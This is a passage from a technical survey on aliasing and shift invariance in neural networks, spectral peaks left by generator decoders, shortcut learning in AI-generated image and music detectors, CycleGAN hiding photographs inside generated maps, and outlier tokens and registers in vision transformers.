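The share of aliased components was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs. In a second experiment, networks with two subsampling steps learned to tell apart 400 wave patterns, many of which become identical when subsampled directly. More feature maps helped when the patterns were noisy, but more layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that different feature maps alias in different ways, so later layers can combine them to recover the original frequency. This would help explain why aliasing does so little harm to accuracy. Ribeiro and Schön tested each photograph in only one position, so their results do not show whether the classifications would stay the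 same if the photograph shifted.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured stability directly in 410 trained classifiers. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a network's output changes as the image begins to move. If T_t shifts an image x by t pixels, then for a classifier f it is

Lf(x) = lim (t → 0) [ f(T_t(x)) − f(x) ] / t.

If a shift of 0.01 pixels changes a class score by 0.002, for example, the derivative is about 0.2 per pixel. When the output should move with the image, the formula shifts it back by t before the subtraction. Squaring the derivative, averaging over many images and dividing by the number of outputs gives the local equivariance error. It is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. (A network with an adaptive grid can have a large error on this measure, because its guarantee does not cover fractions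 of a pixel.)

The measure also shows where the error arises. For a layer h followed by a layer f, the chain rule of calculus gives

L(f ∘ h) = (error of f itself) + (sensitivity of f) × (error of h).

Each layer thus contributes its own error, scaled by how much later layers amplify it. Subsampling and nonlinearities caused much of the error in convolutional networks, while cutting the image into patches contributed the most in vision transformers. The proportions were nearly the same for rotation and scaling, which suggests that aliasing causes those errors too. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the measure to networks that should work the same way at different sampling rates.

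More accurate classifiers had lower errors. Among classifiers of equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more invariant than transformers. Adding Zhang's blur to ResNet-50 reduced the error, but larger models, more data and newer training methods often reduced it further. The 410 classifiers differ in many ways, so the overall trend does not show what caused the improvement. A comparison of three versions of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, is better evidence because only the training differed. Newer training methods reduced the error about as much as the blur did in ResNet-50, even though some, such as blending two training photographs into one, have no obvious connection to shifts.

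Networks can also learn invariance very well when the training data include the relevant transformations. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It misread 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six designs with rotation symmetry built into their layers.

*SEIS* (2026) reports that training ResNet-18 on shifted, rotated and otherwise distorted copies of images raised an equivariance score in its deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), transformers trained on more rotated copies of three-dimensional objects became more invariant to rotation.

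But learned invariance weakens away from the training data. Gruver and colleagues found larger errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on photographs of retinas and microscope images of tissue. The effect was similar in transformers and convolutional networks. Michaeli and colleagues found the same with photographs damaged by noise, blur and other faults. In networks without a full guarantee of invariance, the share of correct answers lost to fractional shifts rose from 5% to as much as 23% as the damage got worse.

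The local equivariance error is also an average, so it can be low even when the labels of some photographs change. The original ConvNeXt, trained with modern methods, is 94.8% consistent, but its accuracy falls from 82.1% to 73.7% if its answer must stay correct under every half-pixel shift. Scale and data therefore reduce the need for a guarantee of invariance, but they have not replaced it in the networks tested so far.

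### When a guarantee is worth its cost

Training on shifted copies is usually enough for classifying ordinary photographs. It made ResNet-18 97.8% consistent on CIFAR-10 and does not slow inference. A guarantee of invariance is more useful when one changed answer can do harm, when images differ from the training data, or when someone may look for a shift that fools the network. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match.

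The added training time depends on which shifts the network must handle. If only whole-pixel shifts matter, even a modest benefit can justify an adaptive grid, which lengthened ConvNeXt's training by about a tenth. Removing aliasing made training five to seven times as long, which is easier to justify for a network that restores video or measures positions, because its output has to follow small movements exactly.

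An invariance guarantee also covers only the changes it was designed for. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that averaging over all positions made a classifier more robust to shifts but not to rotation or scaling. Training on shifted, rotated and scaled copies of images can improve robustness to all three, but it doesn't guarantee invariance.

### Checking a stated guarantee

An exact guarantee holds for any weights, so a tester can check it on an untrained network. Comparing the output numbers is better than comparing the labels, and the differences should be no larger than rounding errors. Michaeli and colleagues also compared the feature maps after a half-pixel shift. There was practically no difference in any layer of their network, but the differences were more than 50% in every layer of the original ConvNeXt and of the version with an adaptive grid.

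The test should include several fractions of a pixel. As *Alias-Free ViT* points out, two copies of an image that are both shifted by half a pixel are a whole number of pixels apart, so an adaptive grid treats them alike. When Michaeli and colleagues added thirds, quarters and other fractions, ConvNeXt with an adaptive grid labelled 76.3% of photographs correctly under every shift, less than the original ConvNeXt's 77.8%.

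Image size and borders also matter. In a row with an odd number of pixels, the even and odd halves have different lengths, so a shift that wraps around no longer just swaps them. When a real camera moves, content leaves one side of the picture and new content enters on the other. Chaman and Dokmanić tested both cases with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows consistency in percent.

| Version | Even size, wrapping around | Odd-sized feature maps, wrapping around | Shifted crops with zeros at the border |
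|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 90.9 | 88.2 | 90.8 |
| Five-pixel blur | 98.2 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Adaptive grid | 100 | 98.1 | 95.1 |
| Adaptive grid and five-pixel blur | 100 | 99.3 | 96.3 |

With shifted crops, the adaptive grid is no more consistent than a simple blur. The alias-free UNet also loses most of its advantage on these crops, scoring 47 decibels compared with 43 for the UNet that Scanvic and colleagues built it from. The alias-free ConvNeXt gained at most 2.9 percentage points over the version with ordinary layers when crops were shifted by up to ten pixels.

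No design can guarantee the same answer for every crop, because the object may leave the picture. But wrap-around shifts do occur in practice, such as when a panoramic camera turns on the spot or an object moves across a uniform background, as in many retinal photographs. Testers can use a uniform background to rule out new content as the cause of a changed answer. If the answer changes while the whole object stays in view, the fault lies in how the network handles sampling or borders.

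## 2022 to 2026: The trace moves to the decoder, and detectors come to depend on it

*Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that most pictures from today's generators come out of a decoder, a separate network that does the final upsampling. All the pictures from one generator therefore carry marks of the same few layers. Researchers can predict some of these marks from the layers alone, and detectors that use the marks can be very accurate. But a detector can recognize the decoder without recognizing generated content, and detector benchmarks often failed to show the difference.

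### How latent diffusion makes an image

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate an image in compressed form. Building and using one takes three steps:

1. Developers train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a photograph into a small grid of numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the photograph from this grid.
2. They train a second network, the denoiser, to remove noise from compressed grids.
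3. To make a picture, the model starts with a grid of random numbers, removes noise over many steps while following a text prompt, and passes the result through the decoder.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion represent a 512 × 512 pixel image as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so the denoiser needs much less computation, but the decoder has to supply the fine detail.

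### Peaks that follow the upsampling factor

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, examined whether diffusion models leave fingerprints as GANs do. For each generator, they averaged the residuals of 1,000 images, as Marra and colleagues had done for GANs, and computed the spectrum of the average. Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE had strong peaks, while ADM and DALL·E 2 had much weaker ones. GLIDE has no autoencoder, so an autoencoder's decoder is not the only possible source of peaks.

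The same grouping appeared when they trained a detector on pictures from Latent Diffusion and tested it on images resized and compressed, as social networks do. Its accuracy was 99.7% for Stable Diffusion but 52.9% for ADM and 50.4% for DALL·E 2, about the same as guessing.

A year later, *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* compared three latent diffusion models. Two have decoders that enlarge the grid fourfold, and their spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. The third enlarges it eightfold and had peaks at multiples of 1/8. Copying the spectrum in each upsampling step would produce peaks at these positions. The spectra of the two fourfold models differed only slightly, although one model was trained on ImageNet and the other on celebrity faces. The eightfold model was trained on pictures of churches, so it differed from the other two in training data as well as upsampling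 factor.

Peaks at multiples of 1/8 can come from JPEG compression as well as from a decoder. JPEG processes an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid that repeats every eight pixels. The researchers also found this grid in uncompressed pictures from two diffusion models. They traced it to the training set, a collection of bedroom photographs that were all medium-quality JPEG files. The models had learned to reproduce the compression marks in those photographs.

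### Predicting the peaks in generated music

Many music generators produce a sequence of compressed codes, which the decoder of a neural codec turns into sound. A neural codec is an autoencoder designed to compress recordings. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) used only the strides of a decoder's layers to calculate where the peaks in its output should lie.

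Inserting one zero after each value leaves two copies of the spectrum, as Xu Zhang and colleagues had shown for image generators. A transposed convolution with stride k inserts k − 1 zeros after each value, so by the same argument it leaves k copies, spaced 1/k cycle per sample apart.

The signals inside a decoder usually have a strong component at frequency zero, because biases and ReLU shift their average value away from zero. Copies of the peak at zero appear at 1/k, 2/k and so on, up to the Nyquist limit of ½. Including the original, this makes

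⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks.

With stride 8, the peaks lie at 0, 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2, so there are five.

The learned kernel can weaken these peaks, but a kernel with few weights is unlikely to remove all of them. Afchar and colleagues state that their result also holds for linear interpolation. But linear interpolation, like nearest-neighbor, removes the copies of the zero-frequency peak and leaves only the weaker copies of other low frequencies.

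When a decoder stacks several such layers, each one copies all the peaks it receives. If the strides multiply to P, a constant input produces peaks at every multiple of 1/P, or ⌊P/2⌋ + 1 in total. The neural codec Encodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320, so at 48,000 samples per second its decoder starts with 150 values per second for each channel.

| Layer | Samples per second | Positions of the peaks | Number of peaks |
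|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 0 Hz | 1 |
| Stride 8 | 1,200 | Every 150 Hz up to 600 Hz | 5 |
| Stride 5 | 6,000 | Every 150 Hz up to 3,000 Hz | 21 |
| Stride 4 | 24,000 | Every 150 Hz up to 12,000 Hz | 81 |
| Stride 2 | 48,000 | Every 150 Hz up to 24,000 Hz | 161 |

Another decoder whose strides have the same product would have peaks at the same frequencies. But each layer also adds its own bias, which strengthens some of the peaks, so their heights can depend on the individual strides. In Encodec, the strengthened peaks are those at multiples of 1,200 Hz and of 6,000 Hz.

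The proof does not cover the nonlinearities, normalization and shortcuts between layers in a real decoder. These might weaken the peaks, so Afchar and colleagues averaged Encodec's spectrum after each upsampling layer. They found peaks at the predicted frequencies, including those that earlier layers had created.

They then tested whether the training data or the learned weights affect where the peaks appear. They trained the decoder of another codec, DAC, four times with the same layers. Two runs used the same music collection with different random starting weights, and the other two used different collections. To make the peaks visible, they averaged each track's spectrum over time, which blurred the melody into a smooth curve, and subtracted the curve's local minimum. All four versions had peaks at the same frequencies, but the heights differed slightly. Afchar and colleagues' description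 of the artifacts as "solely architecture dependent" is therefore accurate for the peaks' positions but not for their heights. This fits the earlier finding that ten image generators with identical layers could still be told apart.

### A detector built on the prediction

If generated music has peaks at fixed frequencies, a detector only needs to check those frequencies. Afchar and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, with one learned weight for each frequency. They first trained it to separate real tracks from copies that had passed through DAC, Encodec or the Musika! music generator's autoencoder. It correctly classified between 99.7% and nearly 100% of the tracks in each group.

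The "synthetic" tracks in this experiment were real songs that a network had compressed and reconstructed. The test therefore shows that the detector recognizes decoder output and would also label a human recording as synthetic if someone had merely stored it with Encodec.

Next, they tested the method on Suno and Udio, two commercial generators whose layers are secret. The table gives the percentage of tracks the detector classified correctly, along with published results for SpecTTTra, a transformer with about 2,000 times as many weights.

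| Source | Used in training | Peak detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real music | Yes | 99.97 | 99 |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Suno v3 | No | 100 | 96 |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.9 | 78 |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.8 | 96 |

The comparison is only approximate because the two detectors were given different real tracks. The real and generated tracks also came from different collections, and differences in processing may have made the task easier. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its layers between the two versions, which would explain the low result for Udio 32. SpecTTTra did much better on that version, which suggests that generated music also contains other clues. According to *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), the streaming service Deezer has deployed the peak detector.

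### When playback speed changes

The theory also predicts that the detector should fail if the peaks move, because its weights are tied to fixed frequencies. Playing a track at 1.25 times its normal speed multiplies every frequency by 1.25, so a peak at 6,000 Hz moves up by 1,500 Hz and one at 12,000 Hz by 3,000 Hz. Shifting all the weights by the same amount would therefore not realign them with the peaks. People often speed up songs for TikTok videos.

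Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, solved this by putting the spectrum on a logarithmic axis, where multiplication becomes addition:

log₂(1.25 · f) = log₂ f + log₂ 1.25 ≈ log₂ f + 0.32.

Every peak now moves by the same distance, 0.32 octaves, so changing the speed shifts the whole pattern of peaks along the axis. The detector slides a learned pattern along the axis, computes a match score at each position, and keeps only the highest. This is a convolution with stride 1 followed by a maximum over all positions. Because it skips no positions, the highest score stays the same when the peaks shift together. The position of the best match also gives the size of the speed change, with an average error of 0.0004.

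The table gives the two designs' F1 scores on music from Suno v5 at speeds between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original. A detector scores 1 if it finds every generated track and flags no real ones.

| Training tracks | Test tracks | Ordinary frequency axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | Original speed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Original speed | Changed speed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Changed speed | Original speed | 0.885 | 0.993 |
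| Changed speed | Changed speed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

Both designs score the same in the first row, so a benchmark of unaltered tracks would give no reason to prefer the new one. Training on tracks with changed speeds helps the old design but lowers its score on unaltered tracks.

A perfectly invariant detector would have scored as well in the second row as in the first. The new design still ranked nearly all the generated tracks above the real ones, but many of the generated tracks fell below its fixed threshold. This is probably because it examines only frequencies between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz, and changing the speed moves some peaks out of this range and others into it.

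The advantage also depends on the generator. For Udio, when both the training and test audio included speed changes, the new design scored 0.855 and the old one 0.842. The detector must also be retrained for each new kind of decoder, because each kind has its own pattern of peaks.

### Compression and size as shortcuts

A detector trains on a set of real files and a set of generated ones, and it can lower its loss by using any consistent difference between them. Corvi and colleagues warned in 2022 that real photographs nearly always contain JPEG traces, whereas researchers usually store generated pictures as PNG files, which lose no information. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors use this difference.

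They examined GenImage, a large benchmark that pairs JPEG photographs from ImageNet with PNG pictures from eight generators. To test whether a detector trained on GenImage used JPEG marks as a shortcut, they gave it real photographs of faces that had never been compressed. It recognized 80.5% of them as real, 94.8% after light JPEG compression, and 100% after strong compression. Compressing generated pictures might also have destroyed genuine traces of the generator, but real photographs contain no such traces, so the detector must have counted JPEG marks as evidence that an image was real.

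Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of a fixed size, while most of the photographs are around 450 pixels wide and high. The detector resizes everything to 224 pixels, which leaves different traces depending on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated pictures in their training set.

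They then built a training set in which both classes had the same JPEG quality and similar sizes, which left 75,000 of 320,000 images. Average accuracy across the eight generators nevertheless rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, which suggests that their earlier score partly reflected image size.

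This is a specification gap in the detectors. Their designers wanted them to recognize generated images, but the training loss and the benchmark only required them to separate one set of files from another. Real and generated files differed in compression and size in the same ways in the training and test sets, so relying on those differences raised the detectors' scores on familiar generators.

Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, therefore tested their detector on sets that remove particular differences between real and generated images. One contains only uncompressed images. Another is a version of GenImage with matched compression. In a third kind, the fake images are generated from automatic descriptions of the real ones, so both classes show similar subjects.

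Compression also misleads music detectors, though it can make them flag real tracks rather than miss generated ones. In *ArtifactNet*, Oh (2026) reports that an early version of a detector labeled 98.7% of real MP3 tracks as generated. After Oh trained it on every track in four formats (uncompressed, MP3, AAC and Opus), the format changed the detector's output by 0.16 rather than 0.95, on a scale of 0 to 1. On a benchmark that Oh also built, the later version flagged 1.5% of real tracks.

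*MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes compressed and otherwise altered tracks among its 361,166 recordings. They describe making these alterations to generated music. Testing a detector on altered generated tracks measures how often it misses them, but not how often it wrongly flags altered human tracks, which was the error in Oh's early version.

### Training on copies from the decoder

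Corvi and colleagues had warned about file formats, but their own detector learned a shortcut from image resizing. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, traced it to a routine training step that crops a random part of each image and resizes it to 256 pixels. All the generated training images were 256 pixels wide, so their crops always had to be enlarged. Many of the real photographs were larger, so the same step sometimes shrank their crops. The detector learned to associate traces of enlargement with generated images. When Rajan and colleagues enlarged real photographs, the detector's scores for them became less reliable.

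Their solution was to pass 179,257 real photographs through the autoencoder of Latent Diffusion, without running the denoiser, and use the copies as the generated class. Each copy has the same subject, size and colors as its original and differs mainly in the marks the autoencoder leaves. They kept the network and the rest of the training the same.

The new detector learned from far fewer examples. With 1,000 training images of each class, it found 83% of the generated test images while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. The older training method found 47% at the same false positive rate. With the full training set, detection of images from Playground, a model with a similar decoder but a much larger denoiser, rose from 82.1% to 94.9%, and to 99.5% when each photograph and its copy were always in the same training batch.

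The subject of the training pictures hardly mattered. Rajan and colleagues also trained the detector on abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs and on the autoencoder's copies of them. The training set contained no photographs and no fully generated pictures, although the network had earlier learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The detector still recognized at least 98% of the unprocessed pictures from each of six generators or families of generators, but it also wrongly flagged about 15% of real photographs as generated.

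Even with aligned data, the detector learned to treat traces of WebP, another compression format, as a sign of a real image, because some of the real photographs contained these traces and the autoencoder did not copy them well. It also detected only 9.6% of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, whose compressed grid has 16 numbers per cell instead of four. The rate was 25.9% when photographs and their copies were in the same batch.

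### When a detector flags a real photograph

Training on autoencoder copies teaches a detector to recognize images that have passed through a certain kind of decoder. This works for images from latent diffusion models with a similar decoder, because they all pass through it, but a real photograph can pass through a decoder too.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested detectors on real photographs before and after passing them through an autoencoder. This step involves no denoiser and leaves the scene as the camera recorded it. The detector of Corvi and colleagues, which was trained on fully generated images rather than copies of photographs, flagged 1% of the photographs as fake before this step and 91% after it. Other detectors also flagged more of the photographs afterwards.

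When someone uses a latent diffusion tool to replace a small object in a photograph, the tool typically sends the whole photograph through the autoencoder, which changes the spectrum everywhere. Nebioglu and colleagues attribute 97% of the change in areas outside the edit to the autoencoder and less than 2% to the denoiser. A detector can therefore correctly flag the photograph without detecting the new object.

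Whether 0.91 is an error rate depends on what the user wants to know. The detector is usually right about whether a neural network has processed a picture, but it is usually wrong about these pictures if a newspaper wants to know whether the event shown took place. Results on ordinary benchmarks do not show this difference, because the benchmarks contain camera photographs and fully generated pictures but no real photographs that have passed through a decoder.

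Some detectors explicitly depend on the decoder. *Déjà VAE* explains that a generated image barely changes when it passes through its own autoencoder again, while a real photograph changes more because it contains fine detail that the decoder cannot reproduce. A detector can therefore use the size of the change to identify generated images without any training.

This test is very specific to one decoder. In one example from *Déjà VAE*, a picture from version 1.0 of the generator SDXL changed three times as much when passed through the nearly identical autoencoder of version 0.9 as through its own. On a collection of web images, none of the autoencoders the researchers tried recovered the signal.

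### Traces from the denoiser

Not all detectors depend on the decoder to this extent. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) studied detectors that use the features of large pretrained vision networks such as DINOv3. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features. For training, they used Grommelt and colleagues' corrected version of GenImage, with generated pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 only.

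The detector with the largest DINOv3 network rated a generated image as more likely to be fake than a real one 98.8% of the time, averaged over ten generators. One of them, PixelDiT, has no autoencoder, and the detector separated its images from real ones almost perfectly. When Cozzolino and colleagues passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the share classified as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%.

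To find out what the detector responds to, they made generated copies of 1,000 real photographs. They compressed each photograph with the autoencoder, used the diffusion model to turn the compressed grid partly into noise, and then had the model remove the noise. Copies made with a moderate amount of noise looked almost the same as the originals, but the detector's score rose quickly with the amount of noise and passed the threshold for "generated" well before the copies became visibly different. Since the autoencoder alone has little effect on the score, most of this rise must come from the diffusion process.

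They then combined the low frequencies of each photograph with the high frequencies of its copy, and vice versa. The detector's output depended mostly on the low frequencies, which suggests that diffusion leaves traces there as well as at the high frequencies where earlier researchers had looked.

Part of this result follows from the detector's design. It shrinks every image to 224 pixels, so for a photograph 512 pixels wide, frequencies above about 0.22 cycles per pixel cannot reach the classifier without aliasing. The detector could hardly have relied on the peaks at 1/4 and above. But shrinking the image does not explain why exchanging only the frequencies below 0.05 was enough to change many answers.

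The compressed grids of the copies also varied less than those of the original photographs, so the diffusion model seems to lose some of the variety of real images. Cozzolino and colleagues made their copies with only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and they do not know how the diffusion process creates the low-frequency traces. Nobody has yet derived from a generator's design where these traces should appear, although researchers have done so for the peaks from upsampling layers.

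## 2017 to 2026: Networks put spare capacity to uses nobody planned

Researchers can calculate the positions of a decoder's spectral peaks from its strides before training. Other unintended behavior depends on what the network learns to do within the constraints its layers set. In one well-documented case, a network that turns photographs into maps learned to store the photograph inside the map. In another, vision transformers learned to store information about the whole image in a few patches of empty background.

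### A photograph inside a map

CycleGAN translates one kind of image into another without needing matched pairs for training. Several detectors were trained on its pictures of horses and apples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) One generator, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Training against two discriminators makes the results look more like real maps and photographs.

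With these parts alone, F could draw a convincing map of the wrong place. Training therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss,

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y a map. It is small when a photograph that has been turned into a map and back matches the original. The designers' hope was that F would have to draw the right roads and buildings, because G needs them to rebuild the photograph.

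But a map contains far less information than a photograph, so many photographs, with different roof colors and trees, correspond to the same map. Suppose a green area contains a tree in half of these photographs, and the tree changes a pixel's brightness by 100 levels. If the map doesn't show whether the tree is there, G's average error at that pixel is at least 50 levels. If F marks the tree by changing the map by one level somewhere, G can reduce the error to zero. The total loss then falls, as long as the discriminator does not react to the mark.

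A color map of 256 × 256 pixels has plenty of room for such marks. It consists of 196,608 numbers, and raising or lowering each by one level can encode one bit. The total is about 24 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues noticed the signal because the reconstructions included details that the generated maps did not appear to contain. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map was plain gray there, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph and with other datasets. The researchers then used adaptive histogram equalization to strengthen the contrast within each small neighborhood of the generated map. This revealed fine variation in areas that had looked empty, which a real map treated the same way did not have.

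To find out whether G used this variation or whether it was a harmless by-product, like the patterns from upsampling layers, Chu and colleagues changed the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the photograph almost as much as noise of any strength could. Noise that varied smoothly over two pixels or more had little effect. G therefore relied mostly on a faint high-frequency signal. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

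They also tested what the signal contained. They edited a tree into a grass field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no damage elsewhere. But the code was not a simple list of objects and places, because each tree changed the map far beyond its own location, and adding one of these changes to the map of a different area did not reliably produce a tree.

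Finally, they searched for small changes to a map that would make G produce a photograph of their choice. This worked with almost any starting map, and the changes were too small to see. The changes needed also became smaller as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to produce them.

### Testing whether a reconstruction is honest

A low reconstruction error can hide a wrong translation. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, trained CycleGAN to turn video game frames into label maps, in which each color stands for one kind of object. In one frame, the network labeled a car as partly building and partly tree, but the second network, which turns label maps back into frames, still restored the car perfectly. It could do so because the label map carried a hidden signal, which the cycle loss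 rewards because it improves reconstruction. This differs from the problem with classifiers, where accuracy only fails to measure sensitivity to shifts.

The three researchers therefore designed a test that removes the signal. Label maps use a fixed set of colors, so replacing every pixel with the nearest color in the set erases faint variation and leaves a correct map intact. Their honesty score measures how much the reconstruction error rises after this replacement. A second score measures how much noise changes the reconstruction.

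They tried two remedies. One adds faint random noise to the map during training, which makes a faint signal useless. The other adds a discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction and has to tell which is which. The table gives results for the video game frames.

| Version | Accuracy of label maps | Rise in error without the signal | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 447 |
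| With noise in training | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94 |
| With extra discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 213 |

Both repaired versions also gave the cycle loss less weight, which may explain part of the improvement. But on aerial photographs, the version with noise kept the original weights, and the rise in error still fell from 21.8 to 12.3. The translations became slightly more accurate in both cases, so the hidden signal had not been improving them.

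Bashkirova and colleagues found signs of the same behavior in two other translation networks, UNIT and a version of MUNIT trained with an added cycle loss. They also found it when CycleGAN translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another, where each picture has exactly one counterpart. A hidden signal can therefore develop even when the two kinds of image contain the same amount of information, though a difference makes the signal more useful.

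### Background patches with very large norms

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a token, which is a long list of numbers. After each self-attention step, a small network processes each token separately. An extra class token, which belongs to no patch, gathers information about the whole image, and classifiers often use only this token. Tasks such as outlining objects use the patch tokens, which should each describe their own part of the image.

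DINOv2 scored very well on standard benchmarks, including some that use patch tokens. But in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that it did much worse than its predecessor, DINO, when combined with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patches. DINOv2's attention maps, which show how much weight the class token gives each patch, also had bright spots in empty background.

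The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms, meaning that at least some of their numbers were very large. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of tokens exceeded 150, or about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually occurred in patches that looked much like their neighbors.

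To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various facts from a single token, a technique called probing.

| What the linear model predicts | From an ordinary token | From an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Pixels of the patch | Error of 18.4 | Error of 25.2 |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
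| Type of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Type of car | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

Outlier tokens contain less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and much more about the whole image. When probes were trained to classify aircraft, accuracy with outlier tokens came close to the 87.3% reached with the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches, discard their content, and use the tokens to store and process global information. Probing shows that this information is present, but not that later layers use it.

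### Registers and the scores that missed the problem

If the network needs storage, designers can provide it outside the image patches. Darcet and colleagues added four tokens with learned starting values to the input and discarded them at the end. They called these registers, after the small memory cells in a processor. Registers increased computation by less than 2%, and the outliers disappeared from the patches. The table compares models trained without and with registers. Object discovery is the percentage of photographs in which LOST located an object correctly.

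| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, trained on labels | 84.7 → 84.7 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on captions | 78.2 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images | 84.3 → 84.8 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so it loses no accuracy if the token for a patch of sky no longer describes the sky. LOST compares the patches with one another, so a few misleading tokens can spoil its result. Registers did not help OpenCLIP because LOST used internal values in which OpenCLIP's outliers hardly showed. Even with registers, DINOv2 still scored below the 61.9% that other researchers had reported for DINO.

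Aliasing also played a small part. In the original DINOv2, outliers tended to occur in vertical stripes. During training, the code had shrunk a 16 × 16 grid of position information to 7 × 7 without a low-pass filter, so some entries received much stronger gradients than others. Adding a filter removed the stripes but not the outliers. Outliers were also more common near the image border, which mostly shows background because photographers tend to center their subjects.

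### Moving the outliers without retraining

Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of a trained network that produces the outliers. In a version of OpenCLIP, the large norms appeared in layer 6, in the small network that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten of its neurons (its individual intermediate values) were consistently very active at the outliers' positions.

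The researchers then selected the ten most active neurons in the layers up to that point. They copied each neuron's highest value to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, which moved the outliers to that patch. When they instead moved the values to an extra token that started as all zeros, the patches had no outliers left.

With this change, DINOv2's object discovery rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. But when Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving their values elsewhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%, which shows that OpenCLIP depended on the outliers.

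Another experiment supports the finding that outliers discard local content. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies an object if someone has written the name of a different object on it. Such writing caused misclassification in 50.5% of the test images. After the researchers moved the outliers onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the image.

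### What registers leave unrepaired

A clean attention map does not guarantee that the output depends on the highlighted patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2 models with registers and recomputed the class token's final attention step using only the patches. In the two smaller models, the result closely matched the normal output. In the two larger ones, most of the attention went to the registers, and the result no longer closely matched the normal output. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the similarity between the two outputs was −0.009 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they were practically unrelated.

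In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the global representation lies on the labeled object. The rate was 68.4% for a ResNet, 42.7% for a vision transformer, and 41.5% for one with registers. Registers removed the large norms, but information about the object was still spread over the background.

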